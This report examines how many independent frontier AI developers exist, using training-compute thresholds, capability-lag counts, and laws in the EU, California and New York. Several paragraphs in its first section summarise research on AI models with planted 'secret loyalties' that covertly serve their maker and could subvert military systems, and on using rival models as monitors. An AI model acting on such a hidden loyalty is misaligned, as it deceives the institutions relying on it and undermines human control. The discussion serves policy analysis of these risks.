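# Counting Independent Frontier AI Developers

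## What is a frontier AI developer, and why does the number matter?

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means a single model can write code, answer medical questions and draft a contract. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all clearly fit this description. Cotra (2026) estimates in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the three have been within a few months of one another in capability for the last couple of years.

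Beyond those three, the lists differ. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful" of companies and laboratories. Epoch AI's company database covers firms whose core business includes training their own models, but Epoch AI says it has no formal selection criteria, and it has so far left out Alibaba for lack of data. Other lists are much looser. The table of major frontier laboratories in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two firms that are known for image generators and don't meet the definition above.

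### How a frontier model comes about

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training means adjusting those numbers until the outputs are good. Several parties contribute to training.

The AI supply chain starts with chip makers. Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Broadcom supplied roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count, with the combined computing power of about two million Nvidia H100 chips. The chips then go into data centres, which house, power and cool them. Companies that own very large data centres and rent out computing are called hyperscalers, and the main ones are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Three hyperscalers together hold 63 percent of the cloud market, according to *Artificial Intelligence*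 (2026), a preprint on the industry's supply chain.

Many developers rent most of their computing from such companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Customers pay for part of this, and investors pay for much of the rest. Some of these investors also own the data centres.

Once it has the chips and money, the developer starts the training run. The model predicts what comes next in a huge body of text and other data, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights after each error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators and researchers often set a threshold at a fixed amount, such as 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performed a quadrillion operations a second would need more than three hundred years to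 reach that threshold. Ten thousand such chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, would need about twelve days, so a developer without access to a very large data centre is very unlikely to reach the frontier this way.

After the main run, the developer trains the model further by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for solving problems whose solutions a program can check, and teaching it what to refuse. Some of the material may come from another model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and a developer can use its own larger model or a rival's.

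The last step is release. The developer can keep the weights private and sell access through an app or a programming interface, or it can publish them. Open weights are published parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. A firm that never paid for a large training run can train them a little further and sell the result under its own name. The result may be quite good. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

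A developer depends on many outsiders that a list of developers leaves out, and some of them could halt its work by refusing to supply it.

### Why people count developers

Writers mostly cite the number as evidence that too few people hold too much power. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quotes Tristan Harris, a technology campaigner, who speaks of "basically six people" determining the future of eight billion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the figure at five companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes merging projects into a joint public-private one among allied countries, which it says would take the world "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, cites as evidence of concentration that only three developers had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult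 science questions, by April 2025.

These figures don't contradict one another, because they count different things (Harris counts people, and Forethought counts the winners of a test). But inferring the danger from the number requires that those counted be able to act separately, and none of the figures shows whether they could.

In *These Parchment Barriers*, the essay that launched the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, Dean observes that political power has always rested on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that AI may remove the need for this cooperation, which has restrained rulers. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether several organisations have comparable AI, since each could resist or expose what another was doing.

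Some policy proposals would combine western development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work, into a single project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson argue that this would concentrate power in several ways. Fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice. No competitor would push the project to sell its best systems widely, so everyone else would have weaker AI than they otherwise might. The project would also grow closer to the US government, because the government would no longer have to divide its limited attention among several firms.

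The case in *AI-Enabled Coups* is more specific, and I'd say harder to dismiss, because it turns on a technical problem.

A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution using it but secretly serves someone else, perhaps the chief executive of the company that trained it. Detecting such a loyalty requires tools about as advanced as those used to plant it. If only one developer has these tools, any audit relies on that developer's systems, which may share the loyalty. If several developers are at a similar level, a government can use one company's models to monitor another's, and an army can buy from more than one supplier, so no single corrupted model controls enough force to seize power.

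Forethought argues that having several makers of military robots offers no protection if they all rely on AI from the same project, because that project could subvert every robot at once. In that case, counting the companies that sign contracts with the army would overstate the protection.

A high count also helps only if the developers are roughly equal in capability, and they may not stay that way. Cotra points out that once AI systems do most of the research on their successors, a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in capability, and four companies far behind the leader would not restrain it much. She would like outsiders to be able to buy any model a company uses internally, partly because it is hard to keep several companies level.

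*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8 percent, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. These are one person's guesses, fed through a simple model, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The more useful point is that a sixth company under the same government adds less protection against that government than against the other five companies.

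### The case for fewer

Competition also gives developers a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple formal model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. According to the abstract, information also increases the risk, so teams may be worse off when they know more about one another.

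The model is deliberately simple, but people inside the industry describe something like it. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa discuss the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who described how a company can see the danger of moving too fast and still not slow down because its competitor won't. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines one remedy, a single global project that could set its own balance between development and safety research. This would require unprecedented coordination between states, and the resulting organisation might become powerful relative to any one of them.

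Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single western project would reduce racing in the West, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside a project can race each other and regulation can restrain separate companies. Rivals also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research. China might respond to a merger by speeding up.

The effect on security is similarly unclear. Each additional developer has weights that someone might steal and defences that might fail. But a single project would attract more determined thieves, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined.

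Some arithmetic shows how both sides can have a point. Suppose each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of producing a dangerously corrupted model. Going from one developer to five raises the chance of at least one corrupted model from 10 percent to 41 percent, but the chance that all five are corrupted is only one in 100,000. People who think one corrupted model is enough for a catastrophe will therefore want fewer developers, while people who think sound models can contain a corrupted one will want more. If the only risk is instead a single event with a 10 percent chance of corrupting all five models, both probabilities are 10 percent, the same as with one developer.

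Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, though they call this very uncertain. People disagree partly because they have different views of how likely misaligned AI is to take control by itself. Hadshar and Davidson put the probability of doom from misalignment below 10 percent, and a reader who puts it much higher has more reason to fear the race.

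The number may change before anyone settles the question. Forethought expects rising training costs to reduce it. Hadshar and Davidson note, however, that economies of scale need not reduce it to one, because two projects can split revenues and still cover their costs if total revenues are more than twice the cost of training. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals. But Gahntz (2026) sets out four scenarios in *Who Wins AI?*, and in one of them training costs fall sharply and more companies catch up.

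### Five companies, one landlord

In a hypothetical AI industry, five companies each have their own staff and code, and each has trained its own model from scratch. The models are about equally good. All five companies rent their computing from the same large cloud provider, have the same investment fund as their largest shareholder, and have all their offices and data centres in the same country. How many independent developers are there?

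If the fear is that Alder's chief executive will plant a secret loyalty in Alder's model, the number of independent developers is close to five. Alder's engineers can't access Birch's training code, and Birch has the tools to examine Alder's model and a commercial motive to publish what it finds. The shared landlord makes little difference, and the shared investor matters only if it can persuade Birch not to publish.

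A hospital that wants a backup in case its AI supplier goes down should instead count the five companies as one developer, because it would lose access to all of them if their shared landlord's network failed. For theft, the count is somewhere between one and five. A spy on Cedar's staff could steal Cedar's weights, but one who breaks into the landlord's systems may get all five companies' weights.

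The investor is harder to classify because the answer depends on what rights its shares carry. If the fund has no votes or board seats, the five companies still make their own decisions, but a fund that helps choose all five boards could press each company to drop the same expensive safety test. It could also run out of money, leaving all five looking for a new backer at the same time. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, described a real version of this risk in The Tribune in November 2026. In *AI's biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power*, she warns of companies that fund, supply and buy from each other, with one of them becoming the industry's de facto bank.

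The five developers might count as only one when it comes to resisting the government of that one country. If the law lets ministers order a developer to hand over its model or remove a safeguard, they can give all five the same order. Five companies could still make this harder than one would, since any of them might go to court or to the newspapers.

When the concern is racing, with each of the five developers afraid of coming second, the ties between them may help rather than harm. The company that owns their machines can stop all five training runs by switching them off. Their shared investor gains little when they cut corners to beat one another, and the government can impose a pause on all of them at once.

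## How many developers pass a training-compute threshold?

The simplest way to count frontier developers is to pick an amount of training compute and list everyone who has trained a model with more. Twelve developers had passed 10^25 FLOP by the middle of 2025, but only one or two had passed 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, explains that compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Whoever runs the data centre may also be able to check the figure.

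### How Epoch AI finds the models

The twelve developers come from a list of models that Epoch AI compiled. Epoch reviewed all the recent releases of seven companies known to have enough hardware (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and looked more briefly at other developers in its database. To find lesser-known developers, it searched public leaderboards for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. It also checked Chinese leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open weights.

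Epoch AI then had to estimate how much compute each candidate had used. This is easiest when the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of text it trained on. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its methods, gives a rule of thumb for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of six comes from two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition), plus about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens would take 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the figure on the list.

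If the developer gives details of its hardware instead, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the top speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed reached in practice, typically 30 to 50 percent in a large run. OpenAI's ImageGPT, for example, used 2,500 chip-days on a chip capable of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30 percent of top speed, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For secretive developers, Epoch AI may have to estimate the number of chips and the training time too. Its GPT-4 figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports of both.

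When neither approach works, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows. It then reads off how much compute the new model's score would normally require and takes the median across benchmarks. Because developers keep getting better results from the same compute, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

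Epoch AI tested the benchmark method by leaving out each model with known training compute in turn and estimating its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a huge training run from a small one, but not to reliably classify models near the threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

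The resulting list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that Epoch AI thinks fell short but can't confidently rule out. Eight of the 33, all from OpenAI or Google, have no numerical estimate. They include the video generators Sora and Veo and "reasoning" models such as o1, which do extra computation while answering and so may not fit the usual curves. Epoch AI included the eight because they perform well and their makers have many chips.

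### From 33 models to twelve developers

OpenAI made eight of the 33 models, Google six and Anthropic five. The following tally groups the developers by the year their first listed model came out.

| Year | Developers crossing 10^25 FLOP for the first time | Total developers | Listed models from that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, Inflection, Google | 3 | 4 |
| 2024 | Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Nvidia, ByteDance, Z.ai, Aramco | 11 | 17 |
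| 2025, to mid-year | Huawei | 12 | 12 |

In the first half of 2025, the list gained twelve models but only one new developer. Companies that had already crossed the threshold made the other eleven models, so rapid growth in the number of models is poor evidence that new competitors are arriving.

The total of twelve is also quite sensitive to the exact threshold. The highest estimates for Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia are all below 2 × 10^25, so doubling the threshold would remove a third of the developers. The total could also be higher than twelve, because the 22 uncertain cases include Kling, a video generator from Kuaishou, a Chinese company that isn't among the twelve.

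Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, is on the list with OpenAI because its Metabrain model used an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, though few people would call the two companies rivals. Passing the threshold shows that an organisation once had the money, chips and staff for one large training run, but it may never have attempted another.

Inflection is a clearer case of this, because it stopped competing to build frontier models. The American start-up reported in November 2023 that it had used about 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2, and it released Inflection-2.5 the following March. Later that month Microsoft hired most of its staff and two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and Inflection turned to selling AI products to businesses. Removing it leaves eleven developers. The same test might remove others, since the list records when a developer crossed the threshold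 but not whether it is still trying to compete. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which forecasts how many models will pass such thresholds, still named Inflection among the newcomers to the frontier a year after most of its staff had left.

The list also leaves out developers that many people would include. Bommasani and colleagues gave examples of frontier models as of March 2025 from eight developers: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Of these, only Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent have no model among the 33.

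### Raising the line to 10^26

Only two models on the list have training-compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and rates that estimate as high-precision. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but calls that figure speculative and suggests a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The number of developers above the threshold is therefore one or two. Kumar and Manning also report two models above 10^26 in April 2025, but Anthropic didn't release Claude Opus 4 until May, so it can't have been one of the two they counted.

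OpenAI and Google may well have passed the threshold too. The highest numerical estimate for an OpenAI model is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5, which would exceed the threshold if the true figure were twice as high. None of the 19 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has a high-precision estimate, so the count is least reliable for the three companies that matter most to it. Apart from xAI's, the high-precision estimates are for models from developers such as Meta, Huawei and Nvidia, which released enough detail to calculate the compute.

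### Why the count rises without new rivals

A fixed threshold becomes easier to reach every year because chips improve and budgets grow. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run of 10^25 FLOP was close to the largest in the world when OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023. The largest known run is now xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer that crosses 10^25 for the first time today adds one to the count, but it has used only about 2 percent as much compute as that run and is hardly a rival to the leaders.

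The number of models also grew quickly at a lower threshold. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) found two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, plus 94 more that had probably crossed the threshold. A regulator who chose 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to identify a few exceptional models would have had well over a hundred to deal with four years later.

Kumar and Manning project this growth to 2028. They start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assume 40 percent of it goes to training released models, falling to 30 percent from 2027. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically took about 90 percent. They fill each size range with randomly drawn models until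 its share of the compute runs out, and repeat this 1,000 times.

Kumar and Manning forecast with 90 percent confidence that, by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. They also consider a relative threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecasts are as follows.

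| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast because the first two rows are running totals, which can't fall, while the last row counts each year separately. But even counting only new models, more exceed the fixed threshold each year. The medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

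The flat bottom row deserves some suspicion, because the projection's assumptions mean the number of models near the top can hardly change. Kumar and Manning assume that compute will stay divided among model sizes as it was, and for every future year they draw the largest model's share of the total from the same range, 5 to 50 percent. Their historical counts of models within a factor of ten of the largest are better evidence, and show no clear upward trend: 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Over the same period, the running total above 10^23 in their data rose from 2 to 54.

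The largest model's share of the compute used for training in a year limits how many developers can have trained at that scale. If one run takes half of the total, at most two developers can have done so, and if it takes 5 percent, at most twenty can. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale, but past shares have varied widely, from 10 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2020, so it is hard to infer a trend from them.

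The second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), uses a somewhat different method. It projects the largest training run's investment, chip performance and duration, then assumes that other models' compute will be distributed below that run as it has been since 2010. Its median forecast is about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Kumar and Manning forecast a similar number for the end of 2026 (24), but only 47 a year later. Epoch AI's alternative scenarios for 2030 range from 61 models if investment stalls to 528 if it booms.

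In Epoch AI's median scenario, the number of new models a year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute rises slowly, reaching 11 in 2030. In the pessimistic scenario, the number is three, because only one or two developers keep paying for the largest runs. Dozens of models can therefore pass the training-compute threshold in a scenario where there is almost no competition to train the largest models.

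When Epoch AI tested its approach on data up to 2022, its predictions for 2024 were reasonably accurate, missing by an average of five models across four thresholds. Neither forecast predicts the number of developers, which Epoch AI leaves to future work. Dividing the forecast number of models by today's average per developer wouldn't give a reliable count, because most of the recently added models came from developers already on the list.

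A relative threshold can be applied to developers on Epoch AI's list, at least for models with numerical estimates, and the resulting count varies widely over time. At the start of 2025 the largest estimate was 5.0 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and all eleven developers that had crossed 10^25 were within a factor of ten of it. Then xAI released Grok-3, which raised the cut-off to 4.6 × 10^25 and left only xAI and Google above it. By mid-2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also had models above the new cut-off, bringing the count to five, the same five that appear both on Epoch AI's list and among the California report's examples.

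Nine developers fell below the threshold on the day one company greatly increased its training compute, though none of the nine had become less capable. Google stayed above it only because of its 2023 model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is well below the new threshold, and Google's other listed models have no numerical estimates. Meta's inclusion depends on a preliminary figure for Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Five is probably a better count of frontier developers in 2025 than twelve, but it is based on very few data points.

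Epoch AI's *AI Models* uses another relative definition, which counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. This avoids the sudden jumps, but a top ten always has ten places, so the useful number would be how many developers hold them.

### What the estimates now miss

Epoch AI's list stops at models from mid-2025, and developers may have crossed either threshold since then. Extending the list has also become harder. The simplest estimate of training compute requires a model's parameter count and dataset size, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the most capable systems are the least transparent, with their developers increasingly withholding both numbers.

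Epoch AI expected the largest training run to keep growing 4.6-fold a year, which would have taken it from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 to about 2 × 10^27 a year later. Yet in September 2026 the largest run Epoch AI listed was still Grok 4, barely bigger than Grok-3. Developers may have slowed the growth of their final runs, or they may have stopped disclosing the figures, and the public data can't show which.

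The final training run may also have become a poorer measure. In a March 2026 article in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research and development compute. Their evidence came from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, so it may not apply to OpenAI or Google. Still, two developers could report equally large final runs while one has far more compute for experiments. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers are shifting compute from training models to generating answers, and that distillation and AI-generated training data make it unclear whose compute to count.

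Efficiency gains weaken the link further. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 every year, which compounds to a factor of between 6 and 150 over three years. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, a developer in 2026 might match it with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the slower rate or 1.4 × 10^23 at the faster rate. Either way, the developer would stay below a threshold that OpenAI crossed to train GPT-4. Better algorithms can therefore keep strong developers out of the count, which works against the inflation described earlier, where cheaper compute brings weaker developers over the threshold.

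### Whom the laws catch

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model shouldn't be classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues list the other criteria it may consider, including benchmark results and having at least 10,000 registered business users.

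The twelve developers on Epoch AI's list are not necessarily the ones that Europe regulates. Kumar and Manning note that the Act doesn't cover models available only elsewhere, such as in China, and may not cover video generators. It might also cover companies that substantially modify someone else's model. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) names Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as examples of companies whose models come under the Act's rules. Mistral, the only European company among them, would have been far below the relative threshold in 2025, with a highest training-compute estimate of 2.1 × 10^25.

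The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the process begins with developers reporting themselves. Citing an earlier AI rule in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies decide for themselves whether a law applies to them, many may conclude that it doesn't.

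California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and other modifications, so a developer could cross the threshold even if its original training run fell short. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer", but the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. By Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, xAI and possibly Anthropic meet the compute threshold. OpenAI and Google, which know their own figures even if outsiders don't, very likely meet it too.

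New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10^26 threshold, but it required more than $100 million in compute spending instead of setting a revenue test. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, so it could have applied to developers whose own training used far less than 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that moved it closer to California's law, including by adopting the $500 million revenue test.

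Both states combine a measure of the model with a measure of the company. Bommasani and colleagues recommended using compute only as a first filter, so a second test makes sense. But they also cautioned against generic tests of company size, because a small firm such as DeepSeek can build a very influential model. A start-up with billions from investors and no product on sale could train the world's largest model and avoid California's heaviest duties until its revenue reached the state's threshold.

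## How many developers are close to the best model?

A compute threshold measures what went into a model. The other way to count is to test the finished models and see how far behind the best one each developer is. A developer's lag is the time since the best model in the world was only as good as that developer's best model is now. This gives a simple counting rule:

a developer counts at lag T if its best model today scores at least as high as the world's best model did T months ago

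To apply the rule, one needs comparable scores for old and new models, and the date on which each record was set.

### One scale for old and new models

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of the models tested on it, so good results on hard benchmarks raise a model's score most. The units are arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, but a 10-point gain should mean the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

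When the index launched, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's "time horizon", a measure calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI reports that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer one month behind trails by slightly more than one point.

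### The count on 1 September 2026

Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 gives the following counts.

| Lag allowed | Date to look up | World's best model then | Score to match | Developers that match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.71 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 156.22 | 5 |
| 12 months | 1 September 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.00 | 10 |

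The next table lists the developers. Each developer's lag starts on the day another model first beat its best model's current score.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Date the record passed that score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | not yet | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 9 June 2026 | 2.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 5 March 2026 | 5.9 |
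| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.12 | 5 March 2026 | 5.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.42 | 5 March 2026 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.15 | 5 February 2026 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.18 | 5 February 2026 | 6.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.16 | 5 February 2026 | 6.8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.02 | 18 November 2025 | 9.4 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.17 | 7 October 2025 | 10.8 |
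| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.76 | 7 August 2025 | 12.8 |

The answer depends heavily on T. The count is two developers at five months, five at six months and eight at seven months. The table can therefore support an argument that AI is a duopoly or that it is a crowded market, using definitions of "close" that differ by only two months.

The six-month count is especially sensitive to small changes in scores and dates. xAI misses the cutoff by 0.07 points, much less than the uncertainty in Grok 4.6's score, which has a 90 percent interval of 154.5 to 158.3. Six months before 5 September was 5 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a score of 158.55. Repeating the count four days later with the same models would give two developers instead of five.

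The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a model's score usually falls between two records, so its lag can be measured from either one. The rule here uses the higher record, which gives the shorter lag. Google's 157.12 falls between records from 5 February and 5 March, so its lag is 6.8 months from the lower record or 5.9 from the higher. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to the data. If the scores to match come from the straight line Epoch AI fits through the record-setting models, the counts of developers within 3, 6 and 12 months are two, two and nine.

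By both methods, Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of a group of six other developers. Moonshot, at the top of that group, leads Meta, at the bottom, by only 2.2 points, which is too small a gap to rank the six with any confidence.

The lag rule also selects different developers than a compute threshold does. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained the April version of V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, yet the August version puts DeepSeek within seven months of the lead. Mistral is over the threshold but more than 20 months behind. The table may leave out some strong developers, because a model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. It includes no models from ByteDance, Tencent or Huawei.

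Newer models from the leaders, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, aren't in the table either, but they can't affect a six-month count until they are six months old. To count at six months on 1 December 2026, a developer must therefore match the 1 June record of 161.71, which is already in the September table. In September, the closest developer below that score was Moonshot, which needed another 4.4 points.

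### A second index

Scores on the ECI can change even when nobody releases a new model, because Epoch AI recalculates them all together as new results come in. An earlier version of the table listed GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.00, which would make OpenAI the leader. Meta's first Muse Spark model fell from 154.57 in that version to 152.56 in the September one, a drop almost as large as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the group of six.

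Changing the index makes a bigger difference. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines results in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. On 4 September it ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. Meta had ranked eighth on the ECI three days earlier. Any cut-off on the Artificial Analysis ranking that includes a third developer must include Meta, whereas a six-month cut-off on the ECI excludes Meta but includes Moonshot, Google and Alibaba.

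The two indices agree on the top two. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on 53, with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 6 points lower. Five days earlier, it had put the gap between the two OpenAI models at 4 points, and its model page gives Astra 57. These differences probably come from revisions to the index. A lag count based on the index would need scores for the old record holders and the new models on the same version, since a developer's measured lag could otherwise grow or shrink because the index changed.

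### Who has led, and how far open weights trail

Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after March 2023, while the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reports in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that a model typically stays on top for about seven weeks.

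The top model changed 17 times in the September table, but the lead passed from one developer to another only nine times. In the other eight cases, OpenAI beat its own record. Only three developers have led since GPT-4 came out. Between Claude 3 Opus's release and 1 September 2026, OpenAI led for about 73 percent of the time, Anthropic for 23 percent and Google for 4 percent. Google's two spells at the top lasted 16 and 23 days.

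All three developers are American. Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been about four months and 8 points behind the best closed models since January 2026. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The months and points are not very consistent, because the frontier rises 14 points a year and so takes nearly seven months to rise 8 points. The lag in months probably depends a good deal on how one matches the models. Under the rule used here, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind when it came out in June 2026.

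The true gap may be larger than any of these figures. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the lag rule makes developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

### What public scores miss

A developer may finish a model months before anyone outside can test it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025, and its ECI score of 147.06 counts from the release date. Before then, o1 led the index at 142.67 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.63. If the December version of o3 was as good as the released one (it may not have been), OpenAI already had a better model than Gemini 2.5 Pro when Google took the lead on the index.

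Unreleased models can make the count too high or too low. The leader may be further ahead than its score shows if it has a better model in-house, and a developer that looks slow may be about to release one that catches up. Google's 157.12 is for a model in its smaller Flash line, and its newest Pro model in the table dates from February, so its place in the group of six may partly reflect what it chose to release.

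Even when a model has been released, the public may be testing a more restricted version than the developer's staff can use. Anthropic's release page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports most results for the company's recent Claude models with safeguards on.

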